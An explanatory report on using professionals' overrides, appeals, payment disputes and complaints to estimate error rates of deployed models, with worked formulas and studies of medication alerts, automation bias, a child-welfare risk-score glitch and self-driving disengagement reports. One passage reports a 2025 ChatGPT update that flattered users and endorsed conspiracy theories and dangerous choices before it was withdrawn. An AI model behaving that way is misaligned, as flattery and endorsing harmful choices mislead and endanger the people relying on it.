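# User overrides, appeals and complaints as signals of errors in deployed models

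## What overrides, appeals and complaints are, and how an error comes to be reported

Overrides, appeals, payment disputes and complaints are objections that people raise against what a deployed model decides or recommends. A deployed model is a machine-learning system in everyday use, such as one that screens insurance claims, flags card payments as fraud, removes posts from a social network or warns nurses that a patient is getting worse. All such models make mistakes, but the organisations running them seldom have a quick way to count those mistakes. Objections are often the first evidence of errors and sometimes the only evidence. Organisations and outside observers therefore use them to judge a model's performance, catch sudden failures, estimate how many errors there are and train the next version. Their usefulness depends on how objections arise, because many errors never lead to one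 and some objections are to correct decisions.

### Why the errors are hard to see

Checking a decision means comparing it with the truth of the case, which machine-learning researchers call the label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts labels by their latency, the gap between the arrival of a case and the arrival of its label. Latency is immediate if the gap is zero, delayed if the label comes later, and infinite if it never comes. For most decisions about people, the label comes late or never. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) notes that confirming a card payment was fraudulent takes weeks, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment firms commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models. With a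 120-day window, if a model started to fail in early January, the labels for its first bad week would not be complete until May.

Infinite latency often has a less obvious cause, in that the decision itself prevents the outcome that would have exposed the error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns how that defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Measuring accuracy on the labeled cases doesn't solve it, because earlier decisions determined which cases have labels. In credit, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports that tests on approved applicants gave a wrong picture of both accuracy and fairness for the whole pool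 of applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model accepts only people whose single feature *x* equals 1. Everyone it accepts turns out well, so the resulting data contain only successes and can't show whether any rejected person would have done just as well.

A similar problem arises in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the others, the researchers use experts' guesses about what would have happened, which they admit are imperfect.

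*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists, among 19 recurring challenges, labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was fraud. People's objections could substitute for missing labels, but the review found that human feedback gets comparatively little coverage as an input to monitoring.

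### Two kinds of error

Suppose an insurer's model screens 1,000 claims and denies the ones it classes as invalid. Suppose also that experts later establish whether each claim was valid, which almost never happens in practice.

| | Claim is invalid | Claim is valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model approves | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model is meant to detect invalid claims, so a denial counts as a "positive". The 40 valid claims it denied are false positives, and the 20 invalid claims it approved are false negatives. Precision is the share of denials that were correct, 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of invalid claims that the model denied, 80 out of 100, or 80%.

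These names depend on what the model is designed to detect. If a lender's model identifies good borrowers, a wrongly refused applicant is a false negative. Naming errors by whom they hurt is often clearer. The 40 wrongful denials are errors against the person, and the 20 wrongful approvals are errors in the person's favour, which the claimants have no reason to report. Appeals against this model will therefore come from the top row of the table. They give some information about precision and almost none about recall.

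Precision also depends on the mix of cases, as Prati and de Faria stress, so it can change even when the model stays just as good. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were invalid, and the model still caught 80% of them and denied the same fraction of valid claims, it would deny 40 invalid claims and about 42 valid ones. Precision would fall from 67% to 49%, so a larger share of the denials would be wrong and should be overturned on appeal.

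### The four signals

An **override** occurs when a professional or operator rejects or changes a model's recommendation. For example, a pharmacist might dismiss an alert about a drug interaction, or a caseworker might approve an application that the model scored as risky. People can override only the recommendations they see, and they usually do so before the recommendations take effect. Overriding takes little effort, perhaps a click and a typed reason, but someone who departs from the model may have to answer for it if the case goes badly. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations or alerts shown. An override is primarily a record of disagreement, because the professional often doesn't know the truth either.

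An **appeal** is a request by the affected person, or by someone acting for them, that the organisation review a decision and change it. The decision has almost always gone against that person. Appealing takes time, paperwork and waiting, but it can restore what the decision took from them. The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by the number of decisions open to appeal. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision. If ten people appeal out of 1,000 and eight of them win, the overturn rate is 80%, but that figure covers only the ten decisions that were appealed.

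In a **payment dispute**, a cardholder tells the bank that a charge is wrong. If the payment is reversed as a result, the reversal is called a chargeback. Filing a dispute takes a phone call or a form, and cardholders are motivated to do it because they want their money back. For a fraud model, disputes mostly concern payments that it let through, so they point to false negatives. A legitimate payment that the model blocked leaves no charge to dispute.

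A **complaint to a third party** goes to someone outside the transaction, such as a regulator, an ombudsman, a newspaper or the public. Anyone can send one about any decision. The sender has to find the right body and write down what happened, often with no prospect of a remedy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, forwards complaints to the financial firm concerned, which must respond.

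Who receives a report affects what can be done about it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) distinguish between collection by the organisation that operates the system, by an organisation that uses it (such as a hospital gathering clinicians' feedback on software that drafts appointment notes) and by outsiders. The operator knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body has little information beyond the reports, but it can apply pressure through the law or the press.

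### From an error to a record

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a paper in the sociology of law, divides the path from harm to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. In its example, a shipyard worker with asbestosis takes it for granted for years that men who install insulation get short of breath. He names the injury when he comes to see his condition as a problem, blames when he holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks one of them for a remedy. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most cases drop out in the early stages, before any institution hears of them.

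For an error by a model it helps to split the path more finely. The error occurs. Someone notices that something is wrong, puts it down to the decision and not to bad luck or their own mistake, knows of a route for objecting, and thinks that filing is worth the trouble. The body that receives the objection must then accept the case, decide it and log it where somebody can count it. The reporting rate, meaning the share of errors of a given kind that end in a recorded objection, is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

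reporting rate = P(notice | error) × P(blame | notice) × P(route | blame) × P(file | route) × P(accept | file) × P(decide | accept) × P(log | decide)

Each probability is conditional on the error and on all the steps before it. With made-up but plausible values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.06, so about 94% of errors leave no record, even though no single step loses more than 60% of the cases that reach it. The product also can't exceed any one of the probabilities. If only one victim in ten notices the error, the reporting rate can't exceed 10%, however simple the form is.

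The formula applies slightly differently to each signal. A professional who overrides a model can do so on the screen in front of them, so whether an error is reported depends almost entirely on whether they notice it and think the correction worth making. A database that publishes complaints on receipt has no "decide" step. For an applicant turned down by a model, noticing the error is probably the hardest part, because the applicant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, observe that people may not know that the system wronged them until they can compare their experience with other people's.

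### An early measurement: consumers in 1975

An early measurement of this chain comes from a survey of consumer purchases. *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) examined how many problems lay behind the complaints that businesses and agencies received. In February and March 1975, volunteers telephoned randomly chosen households in 34 American cities and completed 2,419 interviews. About 80% of the households they contacted agreed to take part. For each of 34 products and services, from tyres to legal advice, the volunteers asked whether the household had bought it in the last year or so, whether it was satisfactory, what the problem was, what anyone had done about it and what came of that. People who called a purchase satisfactory were also asked how it could have been better, and in about one case in six they described a problem much like those dissatisfied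 buyers had raised. Because the interviews started from purchases, the survey also counted those that led to no complaint, which complaint files leave out.

Inflation was high that spring, and many respondents reported only problems with price. Excluding those answers, about 20% of the 28,574 purchases had a problem, and households complained to someone about 42% of these problems. About 56% of those complaints ended to the buyer's satisfaction, or roughly 24 for every 100 problems that buyers noticed. When price problems are included, 1.2% of noticed problems reached a third party such as a consumer agency, court or Better Business Bureau, and more than half of those complaints had never gone to the seller.

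The 42% is an average of rates that varied widely. Households complained about 72% of problems with dentures and hearing aids but only 14% of problems with cosmetics. They also complained more often when the fault was obvious. Among problems they mentioned without prompting, they complained about 66% of the "manifest" ones, such as breakages, wrong items and billing errors, and 42% of those that required judgement, such as poor design or workmanship. As a result, design made up 11.6% of the problems people noticed but only 6.4% of complaints. If the same holds for models, objections will over-represent errors such as duplicated records and mistaken identities, and under-represent risk scores that are somewhat too harsh.

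Several of the figures relate to whether complaining seems worthwhile. Buyers of expensive products complained about 59% of problems when they were paying over a long period and 48% when they had paid cash. Best and Andreasen suggest that an unpaid balance gives the buyer some leverage, though they note that a continuing relationship with the seller may also make complaining easier. People complained about two-thirds of faulty appliance repairs but only about a third of problems with medical or dental care, which Best and Andreasen attribute to deference. Rates also differed between richer and poorer households.

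Best and Andreasen's survey left out defects that buyers can hardly detect, such as a car that protects its occupants badly in a crash, or unnecessary surgery. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, regard this as a limit of all such research, however well designed, because injuries that nobody perceives cannot enter the data. The 42% is therefore a rate among noticed problems, and the rate among all defects was presumably lower. The figure may be somewhat high even for noticed problems, since Best and Andreasen counted every problem with a purchase as voiced if the household had complained about any of them. Nobody inspected the goods to confirm the reported problems. When one family complained that clothes fell apart after a wearing or two, the shop replied that the children could have ripped them.

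### Routes and logs

A survey of buyers reveals little about the last steps in reporting an error, which take place inside the organisation that receives the complaint. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes these steps for one municipality's algorithm. A citizen's complaint passes through the relevant department to the caseworker responsible. Outside reviewers who read the city's public register of algorithms could not tell how this would work in practice, and one doubted that complaining would be an efficient remedy. According to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. Staff may well settle each complaint properly but never tally them, in which case the developers would not hear of a recurring fault.

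At workshops on monitoring deployed AI held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, even specialists said they did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). They added that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. Publicity sometimes takes the place of a formal channel. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, users complained online that it flattered them and endorsed conspiracy theories and dangerous choices, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues think this worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. A dull fault that affects a small group would not get the same publicity.

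### Why a count of reports is not a count of errors

Some reports are mistaken: the decision was correct and the person thought otherwise. The expected number of reports therefore has two parts.

expected reports = (reporting rate × errors) + (mistaken-report rate × correct decisions)

Dai, Gradu and colleagues build their statistical model of reporting on the same sum, written as probabilities within a group of people. The second part, mistaken reports, can easily be the larger, because correct decisions usually far outnumber errors. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and people report 10% of the errors and contest 1% of the correct decisions, the organisation receives 20 justified reports and 98 mistaken ones. They also define a report-to-incidence ratio, which divides all reports by all true incidents. In this example it is 118 to 200, or 0.59, nearly six times the 10% rate at which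 people report errors, so the two measures are not interchangeable. They point out that reports alone are not enough to estimate the reporting rates.

The number of complaints alone is not enough to work out a model's error rate. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 applications with the help of a model and receives 50 complaints, all of them justified. If people report 5% of errors, the model made 1,000 errors and was wrong in 10% of cases. If they report 50%, it made 100 errors and was wrong in 1%. If complaints can also be mistaken, the office should expect 50 complaints even when the model made no errors, provided that one applicant in 200 contests a correct decision. Careful reading of the 50 files would identify the mistaken complaints, but it would not establish whether the model made 1,000 errors or 100, because that depends on the decisions nobody complained about. To learn about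 those, the office needs a random audit, in which experts review decisions drawn at random, whether or not anyone contested them.

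## What professionals' overrides reveal about a model's accuracy

When a doctor dismisses a drug warning or a caseworker rejects a risk score, the override works as a rough test of whether the software was wrong. Like any test, it fails in both directions, since professionals accept some wrong outputs and override some right ones. The override rate therefore mixes the model's error rate with two facts about the people who use it:

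override rate = error rate × share of wrong outputs overridden + (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs overridden

Overrides act like a diagnostic test for model errors. The test's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that professionals override, and its false-positive rate (one minus its specificity) is the share of right outputs they override.

### Two models with the same override rate

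Suppose two models each make 1,000 recommendations. Model A is wrong 5% of the time, and staff override 86% of its wrong recommendations and 6% of its right ones. Model B is wrong 20% of the time, but the staff using it are less alert to errors and override only 30% of its wrong recommendations, along with 5% of its right ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that staff override | 43 | 60 |
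| Right outputs that staff override | 57 | 40 |
| All overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that staff accept | 7 | 140 |

Both models have an override rate of 10%, although Model B makes four times as many errors as Model A and staff accept twenty times as many of its errors. Having experts review the overrides would help a little. They would find 43 real errors for Model A and 60 for Model B, which ranks the models correctly but makes them look much closer than they are, because staff accepted most of Model B's errors.

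### Working back to the error rate

If somebody knows both shares, they can run the formula backwards. Epidemiologists do this when they turn the proportion of people who test positive for a disease into the proportion who have it. They call the method the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the algebra. For overrides it becomes:

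error rate = (override rate − share of right outputs overridden) ÷ (share of wrong outputs overridden − share of right outputs overridden)

Staff would override some outputs even if the model never erred, so the numerator subtracts the share of correct outputs they override. Compared with a correct output, each wrong one raises the expected number of overrides by the difference between the shares of wrong and correct outputs that staff override, so the formula divides by that difference. This gives an error rate of (10 − 6) ÷ (86 − 6), or 5%, for Model A and (10 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 20%, for Model B.

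The correction fails if staff override right and wrong outputs equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the override rate is the same whatever the error rate is. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as an estimated error rate of −2.5% when an analyst uses Model A's shares and the log shows an override rate of 4%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results arise when the assumed shares could not have produced the observed rate, perhaps because the shares came from a different population.

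A more common problem is noise. Even if both shares are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is √(override rate × (1 − override rate) ÷ number of recommendations), divided by the difference between the shares. With 1,000 recommendations, that is about 1.2 percentage points for Model A and 3.8 for Model B. In practice the shares are also estimates, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier validation study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

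Reusing the shares measured for one model can give a wrong error rate for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in a related setting, where one language model grades another's answers and the researcher corrects for the grader's mistakes. Fiedler measures the grader's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the same as the denominator above. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 when it marked answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same correction for both models could reverse the comparison and make the better model look worse with apparent confidence. With overrides, applying Model A's shares to Model B's log would give an estimated error rate of 5% when the true rate was 20%.

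An empty log of overrides can't be corrected, and it could be empty because the software gives staff no way to record that they disagree. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar problem in an automatic check that passes or fails conversations with a food and drink ordering chatbot. The check failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In another test, a language model grader noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use these notes and passed all 220.

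To learn the two shares, experts have to review the outputs that staff accepted as well as those they overrode. Most of the evidence on overrides comes from research on medication alerts, where researchers have mostly reviewed only the overrides.

### Medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order conflicts with the patient's recorded allergies, kidney function or other drugs. The systems in the studies below use rules written by people, not learned from data. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence about machine-learning models, but the studies show how busy professionals treat a computer's advice.

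Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. To judge whether an override was appropriate, pharmacists or doctors typically read the patient's chart and applied criteria drawn from guidelines. These reviewers agreed closely with one another, but the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

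Nanji and colleagues conducted two of the larger studies. The first covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The second covered outpatient care, where the software produced 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate on average. If that sample was typical, clinicians were right to override about 28% of all the outpatient alerts. It is unknown how many of the accepted alerts should also have been overridden.

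Results differ widely between types of alert, which the averages don't show. The table compares Nanji and colleagues' outpatient results with those of Wong and colleagues, who studied six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2016 and 2017.

| Alert about | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: overrides appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: overrides appropriate |
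|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92.0% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12.0% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39.0% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. Judged by override rates alone, the two kinds of alert would have looked equally bad.

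In the intensive care units that Wong and colleagues studied, clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts, and reviewers judged 81.6% of a sample of 2,448 overrides appropriate. The study also checked for harm among patients who had received the drug that the alert concerned. Injuries that the drug had caused or might have caused followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. However, reviewers were certain that the drug had caused the injury in only 4 of the 56 cases, and an observational study can't prove that heeding the alert would have prevented the harm.

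Other studies have found similar results. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. But harm can be rare. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, which identified 7 adverse drug events. Clinicians clearly should have heeded some of these alerts, but most overrides caused no detectable harm.

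### Who overrides, and what the log records

Override rates also vary from person to person. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the other prescribers averaged 70%. If those 40 had treated a larger share of the patients, the overall rate would have risen without any change to the software.

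*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care. It reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and found that 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The percentage may be different for clinicians who override alerts less often.

The log can overstate how often doctors accept alerts. A doctor who cancels an order after an alert appears to have accepted the advice, but may enter the same order again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors did this, and therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

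The reason a clinician selects for overriding an alert doesn't establish whether the alert was wrong. One hospital's software let clinicians choose "Inaccurate warning" when they dismissed an alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) found that they chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides in intensive care. Reviewers examined 93 of these and judged 61 appropriate. They judged none of the 15 drug-interaction overrides appropriate, because each alert had described a real risk to the patient. The clinicians may have thought these warnings inaccurate because intensive-care staff were already watching the patients closely.

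### Alerts that are correct but useless

An override can be appropriate even when the alert is true. Some alerts in Wong and colleagues' study were false, such as warnings about two blood thinners given together when the doctor was stopping one to start the other. Others were true but not useful to doctors. For example, the heart drugs amiodarone and digoxin do interact, but reviewers judged every override of the warning about them appropriate. About half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant.

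Before using the override formula, an analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a wrong output. The amiodarone warning, which doctors override, is correct if "wrong" means false, but it is an error if "wrong" means advice that the doctor should not follow. The two definitions give different error rates for the same log, and the first is closer to what people usually mean by a model's accuracy.

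The same problem occurs with language models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. When Penda audited 100 random cases from the first version, its reviewers gave 85 of the responses 4 or 5 points out of 5 and found none unsafe. Clinicians nevertheless ignored correct and usable advice in many cases. While testing a later version, Penda found that the tool often issued its most serious alert because the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but to satisfy them clinicians would have had to document histories far more thoroughly than the clinics could manage. Penda relaxed the threshold, which would reduce dismissals without making the underlying model more accurate.

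### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings without much thought after seeing too many of them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinicians' overrides, reports that earlier research traced alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure, and that screen design also affects override rates. Software can cause it too. During testing at Penda, a bug meant that acknowledging one red alert caused the tool to check the next part of the notes before the clinician had finished writing. This could set off another red alert, and so on.

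Automation bias is people's habit of following a computer's recommendation despite information that should have made them doubt it. It can take the form of a commission error, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, or an omission error, where someone fails to act because the system gave no warning.

Fatigue and deference push the override rate in opposite directions. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, tired staff who override 95% of its wrong outputs and 85% of its right ones produce an override rate of 86%. With the same model, deferential staff who override 20% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones produce a rate of 3.8%. Both habits also narrow the gap between the shares of wrong and right outputs that staff override, which makes the corrected estimate noisier. An organisation that sets a target for its override rate could easily reward deference.

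A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, tested how much radiologists defer to AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

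Doctors trained in AI still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of doctors diagnosing fictional patients. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that incorrect AI advice reduced clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. Clinicians' existing attitudes towards AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies, so an override rate partly measures what staff thought of AI before they used the model.

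Not every study finds that professionals defer to the model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the test can't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

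Users' approval of a model cannot replace the override rate as evidence of its accuracy. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, a 2026 evaluation in rural Kenya, found that 92% of users agreed that a language-model tool was useful. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct.

### Overrides of a machine-learning model

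*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report enough detail to estimate both shares in the formula for a machine-learning model. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums without help, then diagnosed the same images three months later with a model's predictions. The model was right about the main diagnosis in 95 images, so over the 1,300 assisted readings the clinicians saw 65 wrong predictions and 1,235 right ones.

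The clinicians' first diagnosis had differed from the model's prediction in 499 readings. On the second reading they accepted the prediction in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it, but only 31.7% of the time (33 readings) when they rejected it. Using the rejections as corrected labels for retraining would have given the model 71 wrong labels.

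The published counts imply that clinicians rejected between 51% and 75% of the wrong predictions and between 4% and 6% of the right ones. These are ranges because in some readings the model and the clinician may both have been wrong in different ways. The 8% override rate overstated the model's true error rate of 5%, even though clinicians accepted a quarter to a half of the wrong predictions. The calculation leaves out 33 readings in which clinicians first agreed with a correct prediction and later gave a different, incorrect diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute these to ordinary variation from one reading to the next.

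Experience also made a difference. Professors rejected 34% of the predictions that contradicted their first diagnosis, and junior residents rejected 20%. The professors' final diagnosis was right in 42% of their rejections and the juniors' in 17%. All of these figures come from still images that two experts had classified identically, and most images of healthy ears had been removed, so the shares could be quite different in a clinic. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a disease of the gullet, doctors disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions.

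A log that records only "accept" or "override" also misses some of what clinicians do. *Learning from Disagreement* cites an experiment with AI advice on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which intensive-care clinicians sometimes ignored a recommendation, relied on it, weighed it, or changed part of the plan. A partial change could mean that the model made a small error or that the doctor preferred another way of doing the same thing.

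### Errors that leave nothing to override

Like appeals, overrides of alerts give evidence about precision but not about recall. If prescribing software fails to warn about a dangerous dose, there is no alert to override, so the log has no entry. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, more than 1.8 million orders produced no alert. Some of them may have been dangerous, but the override rate would be the same whether the software had missed ten dangerous orders or ten thousand.

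Overrides of AI Consult also fail to reveal the problems it misses. When the tool finds no problem, it shows a green tick and requires no action, so a clinician who notices a mistake it missed will correct it without having a recommendation to reject. Using the tool can also change the mix of cases it flags. During the study, the share of visits that initially received a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid the problems it flagged. A model could therefore produce fewer alerts, and fewer overrides, without becoming more accurate.

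Hospitals can't rely on staff to separately report problems that prescribing software misses. *Supratherapeutic drug concentration triggers*, a 2026 study of medication safety in intensive care, cites an estimate that voluntary reports capture less than 5% of injuries from drugs. It describes an alternative: searching patient records for signs of harm, such as an order for an antidote or a dangerously high drug level in the blood. This can find cases in which the software gave no warning.

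### When a glitch miscalculated risk scores

When a tool scores every case, fewer of its misses go unnoticed, because staff can also disagree with a low score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one such tool at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

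The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the inputs, often by returning zeros where records existed. Some families had received wrong scores as a result, though the errors were usually small. This let the researchers study how workers responded to wrong scores, which would have been unethical to assign deliberately. They recalculated the correct score for each case and compared it with the one the worker had seen. If workers simply followed the tool, cases with the same displayed score would have the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was correct.

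Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation however low the displayed score was. The results of the investigations support the workers' judgement. In the same range of scores, investigators opened a case or otherwise provided services for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and for 15% of the rest.

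Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases the tool labeled mandatory, and 57% of those labeled mandatory only because of the glitch. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted overestimates. An overestimated score may expose a family to an unnecessary investigation.

These figures also show that an override rate may reveal little about a model's accuracy, even when staff do notice errors. Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory labels overall and 43% of the wrong ones. They must have overridden less than 34% of the correct labels, but perhaps not much less. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, workers would have overridden about 32% of the correct ones, only 11 percentage points below the share for wrong labels. A one-point rise in the override rate would then raise the estimated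 error rate by about nine points. Workers also had good reasons to screen out some correctly scored cases, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught so many of the errors because they heard the calls themselves, could look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers trained alongside the tool might do worse. The glitch was also unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was still available in another system. If the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct records, workers would have had no such discrepancy to find.

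## Override rates as performance measures

Override rates depend on staff as much as on the model, but organisations, regulators and journalists often treat them as performance scores because they are easy to collect and available immediately. People tend to see a low rate as a good sign when they want to know whether the model works, but as a bad sign when they want to know whether anyone is checking it.

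### Takeovers of self-driving cars

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how often the safety driver took control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called each takeover, a kind of override, a disengagement. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release on the year to November 2025, the DMV cautions that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although the number of miles driven per disengagement looks like a safety score.

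Companies' figures were hard to compare because disengagements happened for many different reasons. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rule changes, companies had to report every switch out of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Suppose Company A's cars make 20 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. Its drivers take over at the slightest doubt, so they catch all 20 but also step in 180 times when the car would have been fine. Company B's cars make 50 dangerous mistakes over the same distance, but its drivers wait longer. They catch 40 of the mistakes and step in unnecessarily 10 times. Company A reports a disengagement every 500 miles and Company B one every 2,000, so Company B looks four times better even though its cars make more dangerous mistakes.

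The reports also left out a lot of driving. Companies didn't have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also didn't have to include driving under a deployment permit, which a company can get once it has finished testing. If a company's most reliable cars moved from testing to deployment, its reported rate could get worse even though none of its cars had become less reliable.

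The California DMV dropped the reports in the rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The rules, set out in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the reports with several narrower measures.

| What companies report | What counts | What it can miss |
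|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Takeovers that the company classes as precautionary |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in traffic and somebody has to get it moving | Bad driving that doesn't end in a stop |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking sharply, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Cases where the car should have braked and didn't |
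| Police notices | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | Violations that no officer sees |
| Crashes | The crashes that federal rules already require companies to report | Near misses |

Companies also report the miles they drive in testing, which gives these counts a denominator.

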